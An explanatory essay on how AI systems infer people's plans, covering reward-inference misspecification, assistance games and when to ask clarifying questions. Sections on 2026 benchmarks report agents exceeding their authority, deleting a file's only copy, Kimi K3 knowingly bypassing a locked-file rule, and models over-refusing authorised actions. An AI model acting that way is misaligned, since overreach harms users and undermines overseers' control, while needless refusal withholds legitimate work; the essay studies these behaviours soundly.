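No model of how people plan is perfect. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate ask which errors in the model still let an observer infer a usable reward function. They assume that the observer knows everything the person would do and picks a reward function that would produce this behaviour if the observer's model were right.

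An inferred reward can be "usable" by a weaker or a stronger standard. The weaker standard requires it to have the same best policies as the true reward. The stronger standard requires it to rank all policies in the same order as the true reward, which matters when a system can't find the best policy and has to use a good one instead.

| What the observer assumes | Errors that preserve the best policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
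|---|---|---|
| The person always chooses a best action | None | None (the ranking can be wrong even if the assumption is right) |
| The person is Boltzmann-rational | Any, as long as the best actions are the most likely and every action is possible | A wrong $\beta$ only |
| The person maximises causal entropy | No simple rule | A wrong weight on randomness only |

The Boltzmann model can be quite wrong about how a person chooses and still meet the weaker standard. Suppose a commuter takes the best of three routes half the time and chooses between the other two in some way the model doesn't predict. The observer may misjudge how bad those two are, but it will still identify the best one. This helps with people who are erratic, but not with people who regularly make the same mistake. If Alice usually gives in at the door of the doughnut shop, the observer will conclude that going in is best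 for her.

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor. Suppose someone values a concert tonight at 100 and a play in two days at 120, and discounts the future by 10% a day. The play is worth about 97 to them today, so they choose the concert. An observer that assumes no discounting will infer that they like the concert at least as much as the play. When both are on the same night, it will book the concert, even though the person would prefer the play. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, find this result somewhat surprising, because researchers often choose the discount factor fairly arbitrarily.

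The models are also not robust to wrong assumptions about what each action leads to. Both weaknesses matter especially for plans, because a plan depends on how much a person cares about the future and what they think their actions will achieve.

These results concern exact matches, so they don't show how much harm a slightly wrong discount factor would do. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, by the same researchers, measures the size of the error on a scale where 0 means that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. It finds that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors.

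Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, though they first prove that when actions can vary continuously, as in steering, an observer with an almost perfect model of a person can still infer a hugely wrong reward. Their proof constructs a person with a quirk at exactly the actions the observer happened to see. For example, suppose the observer sees a driver turn the wheel by 12 degrees. If drivers with one particular destination are unusually likely to choose angles within a thousandth of a degree of 12, this hardly affects how they drive overall, but it completely changes what the observer should infer from that turn.

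Real people are unlikely to have quirks that match the data so precisely. Hong and colleagues show that, under a condition called strong log-concavity, the expected error in the reward has a limit:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\big] \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi)\big]$$

Here $\theta^*$ and $\tilde\theta$ are the true and inferred values of the numbers that define the reward, and $\pi^*$ and $\tilde\pi$ are the person's real and assumed behaviour. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, averaged over the situations the person encounters. The constant $c$ measures how sharply behaviour distinguishes one reward from another. Halving the error in the model halves this limit.

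The condition is roughly that if an action becomes less attractive as some reward rises, it can't become attractive again as that reward rises further. Plans can violate this condition. Someone who gains little by arriving early may go to the station for the cheap bus. If arriving early matters more, they take a taxi, and if it matters a great deal, they go to the station for the express train. An observer who sees them set off for the station therefore can't tell whether arriving early matters to them a little or a great deal. Different plans often share a first step, so the guarantee may fail just when an observer most needs to know the plan.

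Hong and colleagues also tested simulated people who were short-sighted, had false beliefs or were still learning the task. They built a model of real behaviour from 10 people playing *Lunar Lander*. In each case, the inferred reward became more accurate as the assumed behaviour got closer to the actual behaviour. But each test had only one unknown number, such as the position of the landing pad.

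*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* criticises Hong and colleagues for comparing rewards by their numerical distance, since two reward functions can be very close and still rank policies in opposite orders, as with rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for going left. It also objects to the assumption that only one reward function fits the data best. Both criticisms are fair, but the two sets of results are compatible. Skalse and Abate look for the worst case among all possible reward functions, while Hong and colleagues test fairly ordinary mistakes with only one unknown. An observer that only has to work out someone's destination is closer to the situation Hong and colleagues test, while one that has to learn everything a person values is closer to Skalse and Abate's.

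### How often do agents exceed their authority?

Zhang and colleagues turned their 44 real cases into AuthorizationBench, a set of 286 tasks. Each task has an instruction, criteria for completing it, and a list of actions that the user didn't authorise. The agent can take those actions but never needs to. The researchers ran four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort, in three agent frameworks (the software that gives a model its tools and runs it), for a total of 24 combinations and 6,864 runs.

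Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% across the combinations. More reasoning made almost no difference (19.1% at high effort and 19.3% at low). In matched tasks, agents exceeded their authority more often under ordinary pressures, such as a vague instruction or a convenient shortcut, than when malicious text was planted where they would read it (23.5% against 17.6%). Agents that consulted the user before finishing exceeded their authority in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest, though this doesn't prove that consulting the user caused the lower rate.

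*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar benchmark, OverEager, with 500 scenarios. In one, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder that contains the only copy of important login details. Three of four agents deleted that copy. *SNARE* (2026) reports overeager behaviour in 19.5% of harmless tasks designed to bring it out. All these rates depend on which tasks the researchers chose, so they don't show how often agents overreach in everyday use.

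### Misreading or disregard?

If agents overreach because they misread what the user wants, then stating the limits clearly should stop them. Qu and colleagues tested this with two versions of 76 scenarios, identical except that one stated what the agent was allowed to do. The three models they ran in Claude Code overreached 0% to 3.9% of the time with the statement and 15.8% to 21.1% of the time without it. But when they checked one model on the full benchmark, where other features of the scenarios also varied, the difference was only 2.6 percentage points. Missing information therefore seems to explain much of the overreach in some scenarios and little in others.

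Lim and Neo ran a similar test with coding sessions in which the agent had to change a file and found it locked. With no rule about locked files, the three models bypassed the lock in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions. When the project's instructions prohibited bypassing it, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro never did, but Kimi K3 still did in 13 sessions. In one of them, Kimi K3 described the rule in its reasoning as "a hard constraint from the project" and then looked for a way round it. This was disregard, since it had clearly understood the rule. In another, it tried to unlock the file, reread the rule and then left the file alone, which looks more like carelessness.

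A test like this can more easily show that an agent disregarded the user's wishes than that it didn't. An agent that stops when given a rule may have misunderstood the user before, or it may have had a good idea of what the user wanted and ignored it until someone stated it explicitly. In one session without the rule, GPT-5.6 Terra identified what Lim and Neo consider a deliberate lock, removed it, and described this as a routine step. So even though Terra later obeyed the rule, we can't conclude that it had misread the situation.

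A better test would be to ask a model whether the user would allow an action, then see whether it takes that action when doing the task itself. If the model judges that the user wouldn't allow the action but takes it anyway, misreading the user can't be the main explanation. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) found that all ten tested models checked with the user less often when doing a task than when judging a proposed action.

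How often an agent overreaches also depends on the framework it runs in. In Qu and colleagues' benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.6 overreached in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but only 1.1% in OpenHands, which tends to stop and ask before continuing. The model probably understood the requests about equally well in both, so most of the gap probably comes from how readily the agent goes ahead without checking. Misreading may still contribute, since an agent that stops to ask does no damage even if it has misread the request, but these studies don't show how much.

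### Harmful plans that don't exist

An observer can also infer a harmful plan from an innocent request. Suppose one person in 10,000 wants to make a poisonous gas, and such a person is 20 times as likely as anyone else to ask which cleaning products they should never mix. The probability that someone who asks means harm is then about 0.2%. An observer that ignores how rare such plans are, and considers only how well they explain the question, would estimate 95%. Kautz's program made the same mistake when it concluded that someone with a gun who went to the bank was there to rob it.

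Some evidence suggests that agents are too cautious. In Pochampally's tests, models held back in 19.4% to 29.0% of the cases where most human annotators would have gone ahead. Holding back included asking for permission, so this doesn't show that the models suspected anyone of meaning harm. Pochampally also cites AgentBoundary, a benchmark in which models often refused authorised actions that looked risky. These refusals are closer to false suspicion because they seem to depend on appearances.

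### When is it safer to ignore the plan?

Inferring the wrong plan can be worse than inferring none. Wan and colleagues' robot did worse on clear requests when it inferred a subgoal first, and Milli and Dragan's robot did worse when it wrongly assumed that people were teaching it.

In the Lisbon example, the assistant that considered plans assumed that 10% of travellers had someone to visit in Lisbon. That estimate could be almost six times too high and the assistant would still make a better decision than the one that ignored plans. Only the assistant that ignored plans booked a six-hour stop in Frankfurt to save 30 euros. If the 10% estimate is right, travellers who chose the Lisbon flight lose an average of 27 euros from the Frankfurt stop. If nobody had anyone to visit, they gain an average of 12 euros. The stop breaks even when about 1.7% of travellers have someone to visit.

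The assistant can tolerate such a large error only because it still treats the other explanations as possible. If it were certain about the sister, it would never learn that a traveller loved long stops, however many they booked. Similarly, in Skalse and Abate's results, the model that allows for mistakes tolerates many errors, while the model that assumes perfect planning tolerates none.

Ignoring the plan is often safer when a request is clear and the assistant only has to carry it out. If Emily's agent had taken her words literally, she would have got her list and kept her emails. Ignoring the plan is less safe when the assistant is learning what someone likes, because it still has to explain their behaviour somehow. The pantry that doesn't account for its owner's plan to eat less infers that the owner wants more Doritos.

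## When should a system ask about the plan instead of guessing it?

Asking someone about their plan takes their time, so whether an assistant should ask depends on how sure it is of its guess and how much harm a wrong guess would do.

Suppose a right guess is worth 10 to the person, a wrong one costs them $L$, and a question costs them $c$. If the assistant's guess is right with probability $p$, acting on it is worth $10p - L(1-p)$ on average. Asking is worth $10 - c$, provided that the person gives a true and complete answer, because the assistant then always does the right thing. Acting is therefore better than asking when

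$$p > 1 - \frac{c}{10+L}$$

Let $c$ be 1. If a wrong guess would delete the only copy of a file, $L$ might be 30, and the assistant should be more than 97.5% sure before it acts. If a wrong guess would only produce an unwanted restaurant suggestion, $L$ might be 2, and the threshold is about 92%. The threshold is high even for this small mistake because $c$ is so small. If the person is driving and $c$ is 4, the threshold for the restaurant suggestion falls to 67%.

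This rule covers a single decision, but an answer can also help with later ones. In the Lisbon example, the assistant thought there was a 12% chance that the traveller enjoyed long stops, so it turned down a stop in Frankfurt that would have saved 30 euros. If it had asked why the traveller chose the Lisbon flight, it would have had a 12% chance of learning that they love long stops, in which case the Frankfurt stop would have been worth 200 euros to them. The question was worth about 24 euros on the Frankfurt trip alone.

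### When answers are unreliable

People sometimes give wrong answers. Suppose there are two possible goals and the person names the right one with probability $q$. Asking is then worth $10q - L(1-q) - c$, and the threshold becomes

$$p > q - \frac{c}{10+L}$$

If people answer correctly 95% of the time, the thresholds fall from 97.5% to 92.5% for the file and from 92% to 87% for the restaurant. An assistant that is more than 95% sure gains nothing by asking, even when asking has no downside, because its guess would still be more likely to be right if the person contradicted it.

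Answers can also be incomplete. If the assistant needs a second question to identify the plan, the penalty for asking rises from 1 to 2, and the original thresholds fall to 95% and 83%.

The rule also relies on the assistant's confidence being accurate. If the assistant isn't considering the person's real plan, it may be 98% sure of a wrong guess and go ahead without asking. This is a reason to ask more often than the rule requires when a mistake would be serious.

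### Assistance games

Designers don't have to program such a rule by hand. In an assistance game, a person and an assistant act in the same environment and share one reward function, but only the person knows it at the start. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, write the total that both players are trying to maximise as

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right]$$

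Here $a^H_t$ and $a^R_t$ are the actions of the person and the assistant at step $t$, and $\theta$ defines the shared goal, such as the tests a piece of software has to pass. The assistant can't see $\theta$, but the person's actions provide evidence about it.

Asking a question is an action in this game. It lowers the reward a little now and can raise it later, so an assistant that plays well will ask when the expected gain exceeds the immediate loss. Waiting can help for the same reason. Suppose an assistant is considering a step that has an 80% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 20% chance of being worth −30. Taking the step immediately is worth 2 on average. If the assistant announces the step and lets the person stop it, the average rises to 8, because the person will stop it if it would do harm. Even if people make the wrong decision 10% of the time, the average is 6.6. An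 assistant that was certain the step was good would gain nothing by waiting.

Laidlaw and colleagues contrast assistance games with reinforcement learning from human feedback, where raters usually score one response at a time. Raters may score a clarifying question lower than a confident answer, so this training discourages asking. It can also reward a system for fooling the rater. In an assistance game, the system's score depends on the person's actual reward, so misleading the person doesn't raise the score.

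The argument depends on the assistant having a good model of how people behave. With a poor model, it may misread what the person does, as Milli and Dragan's robot did when it assumed that people were teaching it.

### Building a house together

Earlier assistance games had at most about twenty possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built one in Minecraft, a computer game in which players build things out of blocks, with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. The person sees a blueprint of a house, but the assistant sees only what the person does. They earn 1 point for each block that either of them correctly places or removes, and lose 1 for each mistake.

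A standard training method failed on this task. The assistant had to learn to predict the house and to act on its predictions at the same time, from a score that also depended on the person's moves. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing.

One part of AssistanceZero's neural network predicts which type of block belongs at each position, and another predicts what the person will do next. A search program then uses these predictions to simulate different sequences of actions and choose a good one. The method extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level. AlphaZero had access to the rules and the score, but AssistanceZero has to estimate both the score and the person's next move.

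Laidlaw and colleagues also needed a simulated person to train the assistant with. Simulated people who planned almost perfectly were poor stand-ins because they finished about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%. The best stand-in combined planning with imitation of five real players and finished 26%. This simulated person needed 245 actions to build a house alone, 241 with an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper, and 179 with AssistanceZero, which built about a quarter of the house.

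In one study, each participant built the same house several times with different helpers. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. They placed and removed significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than when building alone. Participants were impressed by how it learned from corrections. If it had built a wall too high and the person removed one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

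This is good evidence that an assistant can act usefully while unsure of a person's goal. It is weaker evidence about asking, because the assistant could only move and place or remove blocks. Wrong guesses also did little harm. With 1 point at stake either way, placing a block was worthwhile whenever it was more likely to be right than wrong. Laidlaw and colleagues expect that a language model trained this way would learn to ask clarifying questions, but they haven't tested this.

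### Subgoals that the user never mentions

Asking is hard when the user has left something out without noticing. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tourist who asks for a route to an art museum. They don't know that the city has a metro, and expect to cross the river and walk through the centre. They may be looking forward to this but don't mention it, because they think every route goes that way. A planner that knows about the metro will send them by metro instead.

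Mechergui and Sreedharan's tea-making robot had a similar problem, but its user had at least described a plan. Tulli and colleagues' planner has only the stated goal and a set of guesses about how the user thinks the world works. It proceeds as follows:

1. For each guess, it finds the bottlenecks, which are the states that every route to the goal passes through. To test a state, it adds a heavy penalty for passing through it and checks whether the best plan can still avoid it.
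2. It treats all these bottlenecks as possible subgoals, since a user has no reason to mention something they consider unavoidable.
3. It works out which combinations of them it can achieve in the real world.
4. If one plan achieves them all, it follows that plan without asking anything.
5. Otherwise, it asks about one possible subgoal at a time, until it has a plan that is sure to include everything the user wants or knows that no such plan exists.

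The planner first asks about the subgoals it can't achieve. Suppose the bridge is closed. If the tourist wants to cross it, no plan will satisfy them, whatever they answer to other questions. If they don't care about the bridge, the planner may be able to include everything else without asking.

In simulations on 8-by-8 grids, this strategy needed an average of 3.2 questions. Asking about every possible subgoal took 11.6 questions in three of the four types of grid, but only 3.2 in the fourth. The planner needed more than five minutes of computation on grids of this size, and Tulli and colleagues haven't yet tested it with people. The planner also looks only for things the user thinks are unavoidable. If the tourist hopes to pass a particular café but knows of routes that miss it, the planner won't ask about the café.

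### Choosing a useful question

A robot that learns from demonstrations can also ask questions to fill in what the demonstrations left out. Someone who shows a robot how to carry a mug of coffee may focus on keeping it away from a laptop and pay little attention to how close it comes to people. The robot might then wrongly conclude that the person doesn't mind hot coffee near their face.

A robot usually asks the question whose answer should reduce its uncertainty most. Suppose a person answers correctly 90% of the time. If the robot is 50% sure that distance from people matters, the answer should provide 0.53 bits of information. If it is already 95% sure one way or the other, the answer should provide only 0.12 bits. A robot that is wrongly confident because of a poor demonstration will therefore ask about something else.

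Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, correct this before the robot asks anything. They use an earlier technique to sort the task's features into those the person demonstrated well, those they demonstrated poorly, and those that don't matter. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-demonstrated features, discards what it learned about the poorly demonstrated ones, and assumes the rest have almost no effect on the reward. It then shows the person pairs of movements that differ mainly in the features it is unsure about, and asks which they prefer. It can also tell them which feature to concentrate on.

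In simulations, the corrected starting point raised the quality of the robot's behaviour by an average of 13% after five questions and 11% after ten. In a study with 12 people, both the correction and the explanations significantly improved what the robot learned, and they worked better together than separately. The explanations also made the questions easier to answer. But the experimenters told participants what to value and told the robot which feature the demonstrations had missed, so the study doesn't show what happens when the robot misidentifies that feature.

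Directing people's attention to one feature also has a drawback. One participant wasn't sure how much weight to give the named feature relative to the others. In some simulations, a robot that kept asking about one feature got worse after the first few questions, because it learned nothing about how to balance that feature against the rest. People are also asked only which movement they prefer, not why. Someone who wants the mug kept away today because they are wearing a white shirt would give the same answers as someone who always wants it kept away.

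### Do agents ask when they should?

An agent should be more willing to ask when a mistake would do more harm. DelegationBench tests this with pairs of situations meant to differ in only one respect. For example, a user says, "Clean up generated files in my Downloads folder." The agent can reasonably move a file to the Trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days. Deleting the file permanently is riskier, so the agent has more reason to ask first.

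Pochampally tested ten models on 156 situations. In each, the model sees a proposed action and can approve it, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. Making the action irreversible lowered how often models approved it by 17 to 63 percentage points, and raising the stakes lowered it by 0 to 65 points. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agreed with human annotators more often than any other model tested, but higher stakes had no effect on how often it approved actions. The estimates for stakes and reversibility are rough, because about half of the pairs of situations compared also differed in some other way.

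The models' choices changed most when the user hadn't requested the action. They chose to act 78 to 100 percentage points less often than when the user had requested it. The share of human annotators' votes for acting fell much less, from 81% to 53%. In 8 of 12 cases most annotators would still have gone ahead, seemingly because they thought the action fitted what the user was trying to do. There were only three annotators, all computer science students, so other people might judge these cases differently.

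Every model asked less often when it had to do the task itself than when it judged a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask for permission in 47.5% of cases when judging, but ended only 4.2% of tasks with a question when it had tools to use. Gemini 3.6 Flash fell from 40.0% to 6.7%. The models could always have asked during the task, but the instructions didn't mention permission or give them a proposed action to consider. Either difference might explain the drop, and Pochampally's experiment doesn't separate their effects.

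Some questions were also badly designed. Whenever a model asked a question, the simulated user replied "Yes, go ahead with that action." The model then acted 97.5% of the time if it had simply asked for permission, 65% if it had offered an alternative, and 33% if it had asked about timing. A "yes" doesn't answer "Shall I send it now or tomorrow?", so the user has to reply again.

### Permission rules written in advance

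If models judge actions more carefully than they act, a developer could have a separate model review each action and consult the user about the doubtful ones. Users could also write rules in advance, so the agent needs to ask less often. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared both approaches with asking the user about every action.

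The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, each supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond the day's stated goals, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget. One group approved or rejected every action. A second group saw only the actions that a reviewing model had flagged. A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

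| Who decided | Unrequested actions blocked | Questions per person | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user, every time | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| A reviewing model, then the user | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| The user's own rules, then the user | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

People who wrote their own rules got the least protection. Most of their rules (114 of 140) were "ask", which left the decision to the user. When the agent asked, they approved 67% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% in the group that decided everything and 46% in the group with a reviewing model. Users had personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead under the rules.

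This comparison is slightly unfair to the people with rules, because those who chose "never" had already blocked some actions and weren't asked about them. But counting those 31 blocked actions as rejections lowers the approval rate only to 58%. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, though Yan's study doesn't establish why they approved more.

The reviewing model had flagged all seven unrequested actions, so asking at the right moments wasn't enough to stop them. But some approvals were probably sensible. Yan counted an action as unrequested if the stated goals didn't call for it, and most participants in every group approved phoning the airport to confirm the flight. They may have seen this as part of a sensible travel plan. Participants also had nothing real at stake, and people might be stricter with their own bank records.

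The answers were still informative. In the group that decided everything, people approved 94% of the necessary actions and 40% of the unrequested ones. An agent that was 50% sure an action was within the task should therefore become about 70% sure after an approval and 9% sure after a rejection. So a rejection is stronger evidence than an approval about whether an action was part of the person's plan.

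### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2026 version treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value. But OpenAI's announcement of the update, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, says that models also need to understand people's intentions in situations their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection explains how past conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what someone intends and prefers.

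The Spec also limits how far a model should act on its own guesses. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" would undermine that person's control over their own life. If a user is about to send an angry email that they may regret, the model can raise this with them, but it shouldn't treat its prediction that they will change their mind as a decision they have already made. The model should also check with the user if it expects they wouldn't endorse their request on reflection, or if it finds an opportunity they might want.

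Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, takes a similar position. Claude should consider what a user is asking for now, the goal behind the request, and any standards the user wouldn't think to mention. For example, someone who asks Claude to fix one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices but not necessarily fix them. Claude should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

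Both companies therefore want their models to infer plans but leave important decisions to the user. This seems right, because an inferred plan can be wrong or leave out who is supposed to carry out each step. But the principle is difficult to apply. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons at once, so they don't help with hard cases. Pochampally found that three models followed explicit written rules about when to act and when to ask with 97% to 100% accuracy, but a general principle leaves more to the model's judgment. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that OpenAI itself says its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

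### The costs of asking

In Yan's study, people who decided on every action took about 8 seconds each time. That is a short delay if it protects a bank account, but the participants had nothing else to do. Someone who is doing other work while an agent handles a task also loses their train of thought when it interrupts. Frequent questions may also make people less careful, so each extra question can make the others less useful. If none of its questions is urgent, an agent can interrupt less often by asking several together.

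People may also make up an answer on the spot. Bratman's traveller intended to fly home on Sunday but hadn't decided how to get to the airport. If an assistant had asked on Friday, the traveller might have said "by taxi" just to have something to say. If the assistant had then booked the taxi, it would have turned a passing remark into a commitment. It would do better to wait to ask until the choice mattered, or to treat the answer as provisional.

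Some people know their plan but want to keep it private. Suppose the traveller in the Lisbon example was going there for medical treatment. If the assistant asked about the six-hour stop, they might say "I just like a break between flights." The assistant would then record the preference that the question was meant to rule out, with more confidence than if it had never asked.

A question can also reveal what an assistant has inferred. Loupia (2026), in *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, describes a case from the new Model Spec in which a user has told ChatGPT in an earlier conversation that she is pregnant. She later asks it to write to her colleagues about changing restaurants, and ChatGPT should leave the pregnancy out of the message. If her colleagues can see the screen, asking her "Is this because of the pregnancy?" would disclose it just as mentioning it in the message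 would.

The assistant can often avoid the problem by asking only about the part of the plan that affects its next action. Before choosing a restaurant, it can ask whether the menu should include or avoid anything. Before booking the next flight, it can ask whether the traveller would like a long stop this time. Neither question requires the person to give a reason.
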